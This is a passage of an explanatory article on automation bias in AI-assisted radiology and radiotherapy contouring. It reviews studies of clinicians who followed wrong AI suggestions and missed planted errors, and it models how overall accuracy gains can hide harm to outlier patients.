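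By contrast, the readers did better with AI on the 14 patients for whom Lunit raised false alarms, correctly clearing 39% of them, compared with 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram on which Lunit marked three areas, with suspicion scores of 10% to 35%. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on it without AI, but two did with AI. The low scores may have reassured them. Bernstein and colleagues' radiologists saw the word "abnormal" without a score, which could explain why false alarms misled them more.

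### Experience, heat maps and a first opinion

Two further experiments compared readers with different amounts of experience. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study in Milan in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms. The researchers secretly moved 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulges in brain arteries on 20 scans, with and without AI.

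At least two of the false alarms in the aneurysm study came from unusual anatomy. One patient had a funnel-shaped widening where an artery branched off, and another had an artery that split in two and rejoined.

| Experience | Mammograms rated correctly: AI right → AI wrong | Wrong advice followed, Milan | False aneurysm alarms rated unremarkable: without AI → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% → 20% | 42% | 63% → 23% |
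| Medium | 81% → 25% | 37% | 60% → 47% |
| High | 82% → 46% | 30% | 63% → 63% |

Experience helped in all three studies, but it fully protected clinicians only against the false aneurysm alarms, and each percentage in that study comes from just 30 readings.

Junior readers are at a particular disadvantage with outlier patients because they need the most help but have the least experience with which to judge whether the software is right. If a condition affects 1 in 1,000 patients, a trainee who has read 500 scans has a 61% chance of never having seen it, while a specialist who has read 20,000 will have seen about 20 cases.

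In Milan, radiologists followed 36% of the AI's wrong advice without heat maps and 18% with heat maps showing which parts of the image had influenced the AI. The session with heat maps came last, however, so practice may have helped. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with AI and 88.5% with AI and heat maps, but the increase from adding heat maps was not statistically significant.

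Pesapane, who led the Milan study, also advises radiologists to form their own opinion before looking at the AI result, and calls this "the cheapest available protection" in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* Yet his experiment suggests that this offers little protection. When the radiologists saw the AI's advice first, they followed it in 36% of the altered cases. When they gave their own rating first, they still changed a correct rating to match the wrong advice in 34%.

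### Correcting automatic outlines

In radiotherapy, clinicians correct an outline instead of accepting or rejecting a diagnosis. *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy* (Guberina, Khouya and colleagues, 2026) studied this in patients with bladder cancer. The bladder changes shape between scans, so software transfers the outline of the treatment target from one scan to the next and a physician adjusts it. The researchers selected 13 sections of outline where two algorithms disagreed by more than 5 mm, and used nearby landmarks to establish the correct position. Thirteen physicians then corrected the outlines without knowing which algorithm had produced them.

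On average, about 70% of the error remained after physicians made corrections, so an edge that was 10 mm out of place would still be about 7 mm out. The best physician left 43% of the error, and the worst made essentially no improvement. Physicians with more than two years' experience did moderately better than those with less.

Adding reviewers may not help much. When the researchers combined all 13 physicians' corrected outlines into one, 62% of the error remained. The physicians had all started from the same wrong outline, so they tended to err in the same direction.

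Automation bias may not be the only cause. A physician who can't see the target's true edge on a scan has little reason to change the outline, and nobody in this study drew one from scratch for comparison. The researchers also chose sections with large disagreements, so the result may not apply to the rest of the outline.

In *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* (Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues, 2025), two oncologists, each with over ten years' experience, outlined the prostate and nearby organs by hand and later edited outlines produced by the AI software Limbus. The researchers compared both sets with reference outlines that three specialists had agreed on. Editing raised the Dice score for the prostate from 0.74 for the software alone to 0.81 and 0.80 for the two oncologists, but they had scored higher, 0.85 and 0.83, when drawing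 by hand. For the bladder and the heads of the thigh bones, which have clearer edges, the edited outlines overlapped the reference about as well as the manual ones or better.

The two oncologists agreed with each other more when they used the software. The Dice score between them for the prostate rose from 0.78 to 0.89. A hospital that measured only this agreement would have concluded that the software had improved their work.

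Arjmandi and colleagues suggest that the oncologists may have deliberately accepted good-enough outlines to save time. This is plausible, since every treatment plan met the hospital's criteria when the researchers replanned it using the edited outlines. Outlier patients could be different, because errors in their outlines may be much larger. The study excluded anyone whose prostate had been removed or who had a hip implant. It also dropped two patients because a swollen rectum and a catheter would have made their scans recognisable.

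### Visible and hidden errors

How easily a clinician can spot an error depends on what the software displays. Suppose the software mistakes a loop of bowel for the left kidney in a patient who has only a right kidney. A radiologist can see the mistake if the software shows its outlines on the scan, but a table listing a left kidney of 150 ml and a right kidney of 160 ml looks normal. It looks more normal than the correct table, which would list only one kidney.

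A tumour outline that is too small can look plausible even on the scan, because everything inside it is tumour. If the software drew the outline of the man's 10 cm tumour 10 mm inside its edge all the way round, it would leave out 49% of the tumour's volume. If his doctor then corrected the outline only as much as the average physician did in the bladder study, it would still leave out 36%.

None of the experiments above planted a false organ or a large tumour outlined too small, but planted errors in radiotherapy plans show that reviewers can miss even a visible fault. In *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, Nealon, Douglas and colleagues (2023) deleted ten slices from the outline of a treatment target, leaving gaps visible to anyone who scrolled through the scan. In the final version of the test, every physicist missed them. The physicists mostly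 saw this step as a way to move the plan forward, not as a check, and some felt uncomfortable questioning the software or the physicians.

A clearer display can help clinicians catch errors. In the same study, four trainee doctors found 75% of the errors planted in a prescription form. After the researchers rearranged the form, five other trainees found all of them.

Errors that require measurement are harder to catch. Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, asked five physicists to review 20 automated plans for prostate cancer, half of them for patients chosen as difficult cases. Four plans had the wrong safety margin around the target, 3 mm instead of 4 to 6 mm. Two physicists never commented on margins and missed all four errors. The other three found all four, but even the most accurate of them approved only 63% of the plans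 with correct margins. In half the plans, the target's name stated whether the margin was standard, but this made no difference. These errors came from data entry rather than the AI, but noticing that a tumour outline is a few millimetres too small is a similar task.

### Long runs of correct output

The AI was wrong far more often in these experiments than a useful product would be. It was wrong on 13% of the chest X-rays, 30% of the mammograms in Milan and 47% of those in the Lunit study. Suppose 1% of a hospital's patients are outliers and the software fails only on half of them. A clinician would then see an average of 199 correct outputs for every wrong one, whereas Dratsch and colleagues used a run of only ten to build trust. If each check took two minutes, the clinician would spend nearly seven hours checking for every error found. A busy clinician could easily decide to check less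 carefully.

Readers of medical images also miss more cases as a disease becomes rarer, according to Wolfe, a Harvard professor of ophthalmology and radiology quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2025). The same probably applies to rare AI errors. Testing this directly would require comparing clinicians who see one error in 200 outputs with others who see one in five.

Constant warnings are not an easy solution, because clinicians can also reject correct output. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, calls such rejection "algorithmic aversion".

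### When assistance helps overall

Clinicians often do better with AI than without it, as the neurosurgeons did. In *Impact of artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening with mammography*, radiologists' average AUC rose from 0.739 to 0.773 with AI. The radiologists in Bernstein and colleagues' study were also more accurate when the supposed AI was right. Experts may also notice gross abnormalities at once. Seyam and colleagues thought most false haemorrhage alarms after surgery were easy to recognise.

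Radiologists reading mammograms with AI spent more time on the areas it had flagged and less on the rest of the breast, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. This saves effort when the AI has flagged the right place, but it could make a cancer elsewhere easier to miss.

A net gain can hide harm to outlier patients. If the AI is wrong for a share e of patients, and it raises clinicians' accuracy by g when right and lowers it by l when wrong, then

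change in accuracy = (1 − e) × g − e × l

Suppose g is 4 percentage points and l is 30, which are invented but realistic values. The AI then does more harm than good if it is wrong for more than about 12% of patients (4 ÷ 34).

| Patients | AI error rate | Change in clinicians' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (99%) | 3% | +3.0 points |
| Outliers (1%) | 50% | −13.0 points |
| All | 3.5% | +2.8 points |

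A study that reported only the last row would recommend the software for everyone.

The experiments cannot show how many patients come to harm in practice, because the researchers decided how often the AI was wrong and on which cases. A hospital could estimate the number of uncaught errors as

uncaught errors = scans × share of outliers × failure rate on outliers × share of failures that clinicians miss

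For the hypothetical kidney tool that fails on 500 outlier patients a year, about 167 errors would go uncorrected if clinicians missed a third of them. The experiments provide evidence only about the share of errors that clinicians miss, and their participants knew that no patient would suffer from a mistake. Clinicians might take more care with real patients, or less when they are tired and have seen hundreds of correct outputs in a row.
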